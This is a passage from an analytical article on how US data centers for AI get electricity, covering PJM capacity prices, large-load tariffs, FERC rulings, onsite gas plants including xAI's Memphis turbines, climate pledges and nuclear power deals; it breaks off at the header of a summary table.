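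Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total, or 38 percent, to data centers, Utility Dive reports. Over the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, or 46 percent. The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 for the year for each of the 67 million people in PJM's territory. Households will not pay all of that, because businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay a large share, and some utilities own power plants or hold long contracts that protect them from the auction price.

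Capacity is also only one part of the bill. It made up about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5 percent in 2024, while transmission made up 22 percent, according to Utility Dive. Retail bills add the cost of local wires and service. Capacity prices can therefore rise more than tenfold while household bills rise by a much smaller percentage.

Much of the increase came from forecasts of data centers that did not exist yet. The monitor found in a January report, summarized in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), that forecasts of unbuilt data centers had raised capacity prices by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers had raised them by only 4 percent. The association lobbies for large electricity users who want lower prices, but later events support its concern about the forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW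 to cover its shortfall. Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) reports that after utilities lowered their forecasts of large new customers, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the purchase might be as small as 630 MW. By then PJM had already held the July auction.

High capacity prices do little to discourage the companies that cause them. At $325 per megawatt per day, a site that needs one gigawatt of capacity pays about $119 million a year. That is 1.4 percent of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs to own and run a gigawatt of servers.

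### When a large customer lowers rates

A data center can also make electricity cheaper for its neighbors. Much of a utility's cost, such as paying for lines and plants, stays the same however much power it delivers. A customer that buys a lot of power at all hours, including nights when the network has spare capacity, takes over part of that cost.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so it has to collect an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data center then buys another 5 TWh. If serving it requires $300 million a year of new lines and plants, the average falls to 8.7 cents. If it requires $700 million, the average rises to 11.3 cents. Existing customers gain if each new kilowatt-hour adds less fixed cost than the old average. If it adds more, they avoid an increase only if the data center pays the difference.

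Southern Company, which owns utilities in the Southeast, says growth there has already lowered bills for existing customers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has also linked growth in consumption to lower retail prices, according to Blockchain News. But such evidence comes largely from years when many utilities had spare capacity. In PJM in 2026, any sizable new customer needs new plants at today's high construction costs, and until they open, it bids against everyone else for the capacity of existing plants. The argument that growth lowers bills holds for utilities that have spare capacity or whose contracts make new customers pay for the costs they add, but it fits PJM's capacity market poorly.

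### Tariffs, federal rules and a voluntary pledge

Several states have responded with special tariffs for large users. A typical tariff requires a long contract and a minimum payment, so that the customer keeps paying for its lines even if it uses less power than it requested. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio that requires new data centers to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve. The capacity requested from AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Virginia will follow in January 2027 with 14-year contracts for Dominion's largest new customers, who will have to pay for at least 85 percent of the power line capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generation capacity.

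The drop in Ohio is good evidence that many requests were speculative, and that asking developers to commit money removes such requests faster than any engineering study does. Some developers find the terms too strict, but in August 2026 Microsoft complained that data center agreements in Wisconsin failed to protect other ratepayers, according to *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026).

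A state tariff governs what a utility charges its retail customers, but it does not stop a data center in Virginia from raising the capacity price in New Jersey. Small municipal and cooperative utilities, which buy transmission wholesale, told FERC that they could be left paying for upgrades if a neighboring utility's planned data centers were never built.

Only federal rules can deal with that, and they have developed slowly. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to standardize how large customers connect to the grid. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the commission's response, on June 18, 2026, as stopping short of what the administration wanted. FERC told regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. For PJM, it suggested defining a large customer as a new site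 of at least 50 MW. It asked for clear study procedures, published upgrade costs, and an agreement that makes large customers pay costs that other users would otherwise absorb. According to the law firm White & Case, the orders do not cover areas without a regional operator, which include much of the Southeast.

PJM wanted the right to cut off large customers during shortages unless they had brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9 because it intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The commission had earlier denied a complaint from the market monitor about PJM's authority to reject large customers. RTO Insider reports that Shapiro shared the monitor's worry about prices but opposed "rationing" connections.

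PJM also had to delay its special purchase of capacity, which was due to open on September 30. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess," according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) sided with the commission and urged PJM to charge large new users for the generation they need. The new proposals that grid operators filed in November had not yet been adopted.

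On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to cover the cost of all new generation their data centers require. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* quotes President Trump predicting that electricity prices "in many cases, will actually come down". The pledge is voluntary, has no penalty for breaking it, and does not apply to the many other developers who build data centers.

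According to Bowring, a company could not keep the pledge in PJM even if it wanted to. PJM buys capacity for everyone in one auction at one price, so a data center that pays its full share can still push up what a hospital pays. He proposes that data centers contract for their own new plants, with a separate auction and 15-year contracts for those that cannot. Households would then stop paying for capacity bought to serve forecast data centers that never open. This is the most direct remedy proposed, and the hyperscalers can afford it. They would have to accept long commitments, as they already have for chips and buildings.

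### Cutting back for a few hours a year

Utilities build for the few hours when demand is highest, so a large part of the system is idle most of the time. A data center that uses less electricity at peak hours requires fewer new power plants. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much difference this could make.

They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas covering about 95 percent of US demand. They added a constant new load to each area and required it to cut back whenever total demand would have exceeded the area's existing seasonal peak. They increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity the load could have used in a year.

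| Electricity given up in a year | New load that fits | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

In most of the affected hours, the new customers would still have received at least half of their power. Giving up 0.25 percent of a year's computing at a one-gigawatt site would cost the owner about $21 million, far less than the owner would save if the offer brought the connection forward by just one month.

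The 76 GW is an upper limit. Norris and colleagues did not model transmission bottlenecks, so a site might still need a new line even if the region had enough power plants. The spare capacity is also not always where developers want to build. At the 0.5 percent level, PJM could take about 18 GW, but it told stakeholders to expect data centers to add 30 GW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Flexibility would help PJM a great deal, but the region would still need new plants.

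Trials have shown that AI data centers can temporarily cut their power use, though so far only on a small scale. In May 2025 the startup Emerald AI, working with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility in Phoenix, Arizona, cut the power of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand. Emerald's software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and left urgent ones alone. The Stargate site in Abilene has well over a thousand times as many chips as that cluster. In August 2025 Google signed commercial agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce its AI computing when their grids are strained.

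Grid operators are starting to offer earlier connections to large customers that accept interruptions. In June 2026 FERC approved a service under which SPP connects such a customer early and can interrupt its supply until the necessary plants and lines are ready. The arrangement can last at most seven years. It suits training runs and research experiments better than chatbots, because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. A company racing to finish a model may still refuse interruptions, or it might prefer to keep its servers running on batteries or its own generators while it draws less from the grid.

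### Local opposition and water

In a September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center near them and 42 percent opposed one. Within a year, politicians who had courted the industry were backing away from it. *The data center era that's reshaping America* (VandeHei, 2026) describes how Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, who had boasted of a huge Amazon investment in the state, imposed strict requirements on new projects. In Michigan, the Republican nominee for the US Senate backed a one-year moratorium. In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers, through an executive order.

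Many of the refusals come from local governments. The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data center linked to Amazon, after residents objected to its use of water and power in a desert. In Florida, Palm Beach County commissioners rejected a proposal called Project Tango, though the site kept its approval for data center development. A refusal may only move a project to another county, but the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July 2026 that opposition could make data centers harder to finance, because lenders can no longer be confident that a planned site will open.

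Residents often object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, lost farmland and tax breaks. Good evidence supports the complaint about bills in PJM. The complaint about water is weaker nationally, though it can be serious in dry places. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. American public water systems withdraw roughly 39 billion gallons every day, so a year of data center cooling used less than half a day's supply. Power plants consumed about twelve times as much water to generate the data centers' electricity, much of it far from the sites.

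A data center's effect on a town depends on how it is cooled. Evaporating water is cheap and saves electricity, but it uses the most water on hot days, when the town has the least to spare. A sealed system recirculates the same liquid and removes heat with fans, which takes very little water but more electricity. A council worried about its wells can therefore ask for a sealed system, though the data center will then draw more power from the grid.

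### China's larger power supply

China, by contrast, adds power plants and power lines much faster than the United States, but its developers cannot buy enough of the best chips. The figures below come from the IEA, Epoch AI and the two governments' energy agencies.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | About 1,300 GW | About 3,890 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | About 540 GW |
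| Electricity use in 2025 | About 4,200 TWh | About 10,400 TWh |
| Data centers' use in 2024 | About 180 TWh | About 100 TWh |
| Share of computing power in known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% |

The gap in new capacity somewhat overstates China's lead. Most of what China added was solar and wind, which deliver a fraction of their maximum output over a year, and the American figure leaves out small rooftop systems. Consumption is a fairer measure. China used about 500 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, an increase slightly larger than the total used by all the world's data centers in 2025.

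China also builds the lines to move this power. State Grid, the larger of its two main grid companies, plans to invest 4 trillion yuan, about $570 billion, between 2026 and 2030. American companies completed only 322 miles of new lines at 345 kilovolts or above in 2024, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies. In the United States, a long line may need approval from several states and hundreds of landowners, while in China the central government plans the route and a state company builds it.

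China's abundant power partly makes up for its weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, joins 384 of its own accelerators to deliver about 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia GB200 rack, using nearly four times the electricity. A Chinese company can tolerate that inefficiency more easily than an American one waiting seven years for a grid connection in Virginia. But Chinese factories could not make enough accelerators to match what American companies were installing. For now, chips are scarcer than power, because a company without a grid connection can pay to build its own power plant, while one without advanced chips has no comparable way to obtain them.

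## Power built at the site

Power plants built for individual US data centers will supply about 3 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* by Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026). Behind-the-meter power reaches the customer without first passing through the public grid. The paper, from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, also counts binding orders for 75 GW of generating equipment for such plants. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) counts more than 130 GW of proposed behind-the-meter capacity, over 80 percent of it gas.

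Much of this will not be running by 2030. In April the IEA estimated that 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas might power data centers by then, and its satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. Orders have grown quickly since, so that range may be too low. But a site without a grid connection needs many spare generators, so 75 GW of equipment would serve well under 75 GW of demand.

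### What an earlier opening is worth

Suppose a company has one gigawatt of servers and can start running them a year earlier if it builds a gas plant instead of waiting for a grid connection. The assumptions below are deliberately unfavorable to the gas plant.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of idle IT hardware | $7.2 billion a year | Epoch AI's rates, if the servers have arrived and cannot be used elsewhere |
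| Electricity use | 7.1 TWh a year | Servers at 71% of maximum power, plus 14% for cooling and other overheads |
| Grid power | $90 per megawatt-hour (MWh) | Bottom of Rabobank's range |
| Onsite power | $165 per MWh | Top of Rabobank's range, including spare units |
| Years of paying the difference | 10 | Period over which Rabobank spreads the plant's cost |

The difference of $75 per MWh comes to about $530 million a year, or $5.3 billion over ten years. The plant is still worth building, because opening a year earlier avoids wasting $7.2 billion of hardware. The case for building is stronger on more typical assumptions. Rabobank's *The marathon* (2026) puts power from gas engines at $107 per MWh if they run for five years, against $86 for average industrial grid power. The extra cost over five years is about $750 million, which the company recovers by opening five weeks sooner.

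Holbrook and colleagues make a much bolder estimate. A power plant for one gigawatt of computing would cost about $5 billion, and selling a model's output would bring in up to $100 billion per gigawatt per year, so the plant would pay for itself in 20 days. That revenue is a best case, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year in July 2026 using well over one gigawatt.

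The weakest assumption in the table is that the servers would otherwise sit idle. A company that knows its connection will be late can postpone its chip order, and then it loses only the profit it would have made in the meantime. The onsite plant also has to be ready on time. The developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico first applied for permits for two turbine plants, with operating limits that kept one plant's emissions 1.1 tons a year below the federal threshold for a full pollution review. After the state objected and the public submitted about 7,155 comments, the developer switched to fuel cells. In August 2026 the state's supreme court halted the permit proceedings. The gas pipeline had also missed its contractual date.

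### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar

Developers can choose among several kinds of gas equipment. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat from a large gas turbine to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for power generation, and gas engines work much like the engines in trucks and ships. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

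| Source | Delivery after order | Cost per MWh | Reliability without a grid | Emissions at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 3–7 years | $101 | Good, but large units need large spares | About 0.4 tons of CO2 per MWh; nitrogen oxides |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 1–2 years | $106 | Good; they reach full power in minutes | About 0.6 tons of CO2 per MWh; nitrogen oxides |
| Gas engines | 1–2 years | $107 | Good; one failure matters little, but maintenance is heavy | 0.4–0.5 tons of CO2 per MWh; nitrogen oxides |
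| Fuel cells | From 3 months | About $150 | Unproven at gigawatt scale | CO2, but very little nitrogen oxide |
| Solar with batteries | 1–3 years | $61–156 | Poor without backup | None |

The delivery times and the first three costs are Rabobank's, with the cost of the equipment spread over five years of use. The fuel-cell cost is a rough calculation. According to Rabobank's figures, fuel cells cost about $1,650 per kilowatt more to buy than engines, which adds $42 per MWh over five years if the cells run 90 percent of the time and cost the same as engines to fuel and maintain.

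The solar range comes from Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026). It covers a plant's lifetime costs but not a system that could run a data center all night, so it makes solar look too cheap in this comparison. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) warns in *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) that comparing such costs across technologies is misleading.

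The carbon figures for turbines also follow from Lazard's calculations. A carbon price of $20 a ton adds $8 per MWh to the cost of power from combined-cycle turbines and $12 to the cost from the simpler turbines that utilities use at peak times, so they emit about 0.4 and 0.6 tons per MWh, respectively. The figure for engines is based on their fuel consumption.

Rabobank estimates that the cost of combined-cycle power falls to about $55 per MWh if the plant runs for 15 years, while the cost of power from engines and aeroderivatives returns to around $100 in year ten, when they need rebuilding. Engines and aeroderivatives, which companies can get soonest, are therefore good for temporary supply but expensive to use permanently.

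### The turbine backlog and the need for spares

GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, ended 2025 with an 83 GW backlog stretching into 2029. Holbrook and colleagues found that by September 2026, the first free delivery slots were past 2030. Data centers compete with utilities for these machines, so a turbine that goes to a private site may delay a plant for the public grid. Some buyers have paid deposits without having a site, and a few have resold their places in the queue. One place sold for 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent with all costs included.

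Engine makers are expanding faster. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and its competitor INNIO expects its output to grow from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. As a result, orders of power equipment for data centers have shifted toward engines.

An off-grid site needs spare generators because it can't import power when one fails. Suppose a site always needs 1,000 MW, even with one turbine broken and another under repair. It would need five turbines of 400 MW, for a total of 2,000 MW, or 22 turbines of 50 MW, for a total of 1,100 MW. Real sites with many small machines need a larger margin than this, because more than two will often be out of service at once. The IEA estimates that onsite gas capacity has to exceed demand by 30 to 70 percent. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which was close to opening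 in September, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. They total over 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of computing, although some of the difference goes to cooling.

Even with spares, isolated sites may be less reliable than the grid. The average US grid connection works 99.93 percent of the time, or all but about six hours a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects plan for 99 or 99.9 percent, which allows about 88 or 9 hours a year without power. That is tolerable for many training jobs, and some operators now accept more interruptions in exchange for cheaper buildings.

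AI computing also strains generators. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, fast enough to wear out turbine shafts, and the company installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. An isolated site that relies on solar panels, batteries or fuel cells needs extra equipment to cut off short circuits. In a short circuit, an engine or turbine delivers five to ten times its normal current, which trips the circuit breakers, but the electronics of these other sources limit them to at most about twice their normal current.

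### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI did more than any other company to make onsite gas normal. At Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, it deployed up to 35 mobile turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center says it ran them without the necessary air permits. Shelby County later permitted turbines at the site, and in December 2025 its air pollution board dismissed an appeal as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online timeline. Colossus 1 has since moved toward grid power, with the generators as backup.

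For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the plant's turbines needed no permit, because they stood on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. By December xAI had installed 27 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW.

The number of turbines kept growing. On March 10, 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines, and in April the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization, and two local groups appealed the permit. Recent court filings put the number of mobile and temporary turbines at 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). A month later, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice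 what it has admitted* (2026) cited regulators' emails showing 59 without permits.

The NAACP had also sued xAI in April under the federal Clean Air Act. It says the original 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. If the turbines ran all year, that would be about 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the rate that Holbrook and colleagues use as an example for turbines with pollution controls. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a much higher alleged figure of over 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde. The larger number of turbines explains only part of the difference, since 59 of the same kind would emit about 3,700 tons. According to Stanciuc, about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. In a separate class action, residents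 complain that almost constant noise disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes.

xAI argued that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources, that it had relied on the regulator's advice, and that private groups had no constitutional right to bring such cases. The US Justice Department took its side, citing national security and the military's use of xAI's Grok model. The court rejected the department's attempt to end the case on October 19 and xAI's on October 30. Judge Debra Brown accepted that Mississippi had told xAI of its view but held that this did not bind the court, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports.

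The October ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine per day, the maximum for 27 turbines would be about $1.2 billion a year. At Epoch AI's rates, leaving half a gigawatt of IT hardware idle costs about $3.6 billion a year, so even the maximum fine might have cost xAI less than waiting. An order to install controls or shut turbines down would matter more than a fine.

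### What the US grid is adding

Most of the new capacity on the public grid is solar and batteries, which developers can build quickly. Developers planned to add 86 GW from all sources in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The table converts the capacity of the main sources into energy using capacity factors, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant delivers over a year.

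| Source | Planned for 2026 | Capacity factor | Energy in a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 24% | 91 TWh |
| Batteries | 24 GW | – | None; they store energy |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 35% | 36 TWh |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 60% | 33 TWh |

The solar and wind capacity factors are estimates from the capacity and generation forecasts in EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The 60 percent assumed for gas suits combined-cycle plants, but these make up only about half of the planned gas capacity, so 33 TWh is probably too high. Solar has almost seven times the capacity of gas in these plans but would deliver less than three times the energy. Gas plants can also run on a windless winter night, when solar panels produce nothing and most batteries would be empty within hours.

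Not all of the planned capacity will be built in 2026. By November, EIA expected solar capacity to grow by about 31 GW over the year. Battery operators had added 8.3 GW by the end of June and planned another 14 GW by December, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026).

The same arithmetic shows why few companies try to run a large site on solar alone. The one-gigawatt site in the example uses 7.1 TWh a year, which would take about 3.4 GW of panels. At Rabobank's prices, these would cost $3.9 billion to $5.4 billion, roughly as much as the gas plant. The site would also need about 11 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a 14-hour winter night, and more for cloudy weeks. The data center developer Crusoe and its partner Redwood Materials run a small site in Nevada on 12 MW of solar and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. With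 the grid as backup, that site was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months. The one-gigawatt site would need about 180 times as much storage.

### Gas and the climate pledges

The largest companies made their climate pledges before they began ordering gas plants. Google aims to halve its emissions from 2019 levels by 2030 and offset the rest, but it reported 11.5 million tons for 2024, 51 percent more than in 2019. Microsoft promised that by 2030 it would remove more carbon than it emits, but its emissions in the 2024 financial year were 23 percent higher than in 2020. Amazon's target is net zero by 2040. Its emissions rose 6 percent in 2024, to about 68 million tons.

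These totals predate most of the onsite gas. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies, is installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines at a campus in Armstrong County. If those turbines average 60 percent of their capacity and emit 0.6 tons per MWh, they will produce about 2.9 million tons of CO2 a year. If Google halved its 2019 emissions, the whole company would emit about 3.8 million tons a year.

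Google has acknowledged that its goals have become harder to reach, and Microsoft has attributed its increase to the growth of AI and cloud computing. Neither has dropped its target. Both also point to their large purchases of clean power. According to the IEA, technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and data center companies' contracts equal almost half of the electricity the sector uses. But under the usual accounting rules, a company cannot use renewable certificates to cancel the emissions of a turbine it owns.

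The effect on the world's climate is smaller than the effect on these pledges. The IEA expects data center emissions to double to around 350 million tons in 2035, about 2 percent of the electricity sector's total. Much depends on whether the gas plants prove temporary. Engines can become backup generators once the site is connected to the grid, but a combined-cycle plant that produces power for $55 per MWh in its fifteenth year would be cheaper than the grid, so its owner would have little financial reason to turn it off.

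## Nuclear power

A nuclear reactor emits almost no carbon and, unlike solar panels, runs day and night, so it suits a company that has promised to cut its emissions and needs a gigawatt all year. The reactor splits uranium atoms, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. American reactors deliver about 90 percent of their maximum output over a year, so one gigawatt of capacity produces about 7.9 TWh, a little more than a one-gigawatt AI site uses. The plant also takes up far less land than the 3.4 GW of solar panels such a site would need, and unlike a gas plant, it needs no pipeline.

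A data center can't rely on one reactor alone, because the reactor stops for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel and a fault can shut it down without warning. Most of the deals therefore deliver the power to the public grid. The usual contract is a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term agreement to buy a plant's output.

*Beyond the Hype* (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counted up to 13 GW of nuclear capacity in the hyperscalers' announcements as of March 2026. About 5 GW of that comes from reactors that were already running.

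### Buying from plants that already run

Constellation Energy had planned to close its Clinton plant in Illinois in 2027 for financial reasons. In 2025 Meta signed a 20-year agreement covering the plant's 1,121 MW, and Constellation reversed its plan. Meta buys clean energy credits, certificates that let it count the plant's carbon-free output toward its own climate target. Clinton still sells the electricity itself to the regional market, not to Meta.

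The deal may have kept the Clinton plant from closing, but it adds no new supply. Clinton produces about 8.8 TWh a year at a 90 percent capacity factor. If efficient gas plants had replaced that output, they would have emitted about 3.5 million tons of CO2 a year.

Meta's next deal was larger. In January 2026 Vistra agreed to sell it 2,176 MW from the Perry and Davis-Besse plants in Ohio, along with 433 MW from uprates at those two plants and Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania (Vistra, 2026). An uprate is an equipment upgrade that lets a plant produce more. Vistra advertises that more than 15 percent of the contracted capacity will be new; the rest, over 80 percent, already exists. According to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*, Vistra expected to begin supplying Meta from Perry in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse a year later. The uprates need regulatory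 approval and take longer, with the full capacity due by 2034, according to Vistra's law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026).

Vistra also points out that all three plants were heading for retirement as recently as 2020. By 2026 they would probably have stayed open even without Meta. At the PJM capacity price for 2024/2025, the 2,176 MW would have earned about $23 million a year for being available, compared with about $258 million at the price for 2028/2029. Meta's money matters more for the uprates, because a 20-year contract makes it easier to justify new equipment.

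Amazon first tried to draw power from a reactor without going through the grid. It bought a data center campus beside Talen Energy's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania and proposed connecting it directly to the plant. FERC rejected the proposal in November 2024 because it found that the agreement did not adequately protect other customers from unfair costs. A data center connected directly to a reactor pays less toward transmission lines, even if it relies on them whenever the reactor stops, so other customers pay more.

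In June 2025 Amazon and Talen replaced the plan with one that sends the power through the grid. Amazon can buy up to 1.9 GW until 2042, and a separate agreement with Vistra, starting in 2027, covers another 1.2 GW. Deliveries under both will reach the full amount by 2032. These contracts get Amazon firm power much sooner than a new reactor could. But they add no supply to PJM, which is already short of capacity, so others will have to build plants to meet the added demand from Amazon's data centers. Many of those plants will burn gas, even though Amazon can describe its own supply as carbon-free.

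### Restarting closed plants

Microsoft's main nuclear deal is meant to bring back lost supply. Constellation closed Unit 1 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 2019 for financial reasons. The neighboring Unit 2 had partly melted down in 1979, which turned many Americans against nuclear power, but Unit 1 was unharmed and operated safely until it closed. Constellation has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it in 2027. Microsoft will buy all 835 MW of its output for 20 years.

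Constellation expected to invest about $1.6 billion in Crane, helped by a $1 billion federal loan. That is $1.9 billion per gigawatt, less than half Holbrook and colleagues' estimate for an onsite gas plant. Crane also avoids much of the wait for a grid connection because FERC allowed it to take over connection rights for 760 MW from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

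By late September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had finished its environmental review and found no significant impact. Constellation said then that the work was ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The NRC still had to decide on an exemption and three license amendments. If granted, these would let Crane run only until April 2034, when its old license expires, so Constellation will need a further extension to supply Microsoft for the full 20 years.

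Google has a similar agreement for Duane Arnold, a 615 MW plant in Iowa. NextEra Energy had scheduled it to close in October 2020, partly because wind and other sources were cheaper, but a storm damaged it that August and it never reopened. The restart is planned for early 2029, and Google's contract runs for 25 years (World Nuclear News, *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart*, 2026). Iowa's utility regulator approved the project in June 2026, and in September the Department of Energy completed a loan of up to $1.9 billion. Google will take most of the power, and federal regulators had not yet approved the restart, according to *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (Stan, 2026).

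The third American restart is Palisades in Michigan, which has no contract with a large technology company. Together, the three plants would supply 2.25 GW, with federal loans of up to $4.4 billion. As of mid-October, no commercial reactor was known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, considers restarting a plant complicated but relatively straightforward. The owners have to rehire and retrain staff, check every system, secure fuel and regain their licenses.

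Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the owners are not spending enough to protect plants of that age against more severe weather. The storm at Duane Arnold partly supports his objection. Restarts are also limited to plants that have not been dismantled. Together, the three plants would produce about 18 TWh a year, roughly what two and a half one-gigawatt AI sites use.

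### New small reactors

The remaining deals depend on small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce up to about 300 MW and which companies hope to assemble largely from factory-made parts. TerraPower's reactors are slightly larger, at 345 MW. None of these designs was operating at commercial scale in the United States when Pendleton and Schuessler wrote.

Google's partner Kairos Power is developing a reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that uses molten salt instead of water as its coolant. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, will buy up to 50 MW from the reactor starting in 2030 and feed the power into the grid that serves Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. Kairos and Google hope to reach 500 MW by 2035. Google has also agreed to help the developer Elementl prepare three sites of 600 MW each for 2035. Elementl will choose the reactors later, so 1.8 GW of the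 13 GW has no reactor design yet.

Amazon chose X-energy, which makes 80 MW helium-cooled reactors. They plan to build four with the utility Energy Northwest at the Cascade site in Washington State. Construction should begin by 2030 and the plant should open in the mid-2030s. It could later expand to almost 1 GW. On November 9, 2026, the NRC approved construction of four X-energy reactors at a Dow chemical complex in Texas, according to Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026). That plant will supply steam and electricity to Dow and has no connection with Amazon's data centers, but X-energy may build it first and apply what it learns to Cascade.

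Meta has made the largest commitments on paper. It will support early work on two of TerraPower's Natrium reactors, which use liquid sodium as coolant and store heat in molten salt. The two reactors could open as early as 2032, and Meta has rights to energy from up to six more by 2035. ANS's *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* notes that the companies had not chosen a location for any of the eight when they announced the deal.

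TerraPower is still building its first Natrium plant, in Kemmerer, Wyoming, for other customers. In September 2026 it parted with the engineering company Bechtel, its construction partner since 2020. World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reports that TerraPower will seek new bids for the main contract. *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that TerraPower still plans to open the plant in 2031. Even if it does, Meta's first two units would follow only about a year later, so TerraPower would have to do most of the construction on them before it knew how well the first plant ran.

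Oklo, Meta's other partner, plans a campus of 75 MW reactors in Pike County, Ohio. Latitude Media's *Meta strikes 6.6 GW nuclear deal to fuel its AI supercluster* gives 2030 as the earliest date for the first ones. The planned 1.2 GW would take 16 reactors. Oklo hopes to have them all running by 2034, so it would have to finish three or four a year.

Meta (2026) presented its January agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo as "unlocking up to 6.6 GW". A third of that capacity was already running in Ohio, and about 60 percent depends on TerraPower and Oklo.

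### How much the deals would add

The table lists the main deals, with the month of the information where it is older than September 2026.

| Deal | Capacity | New supply? | Promised date | Status in late 2026 |
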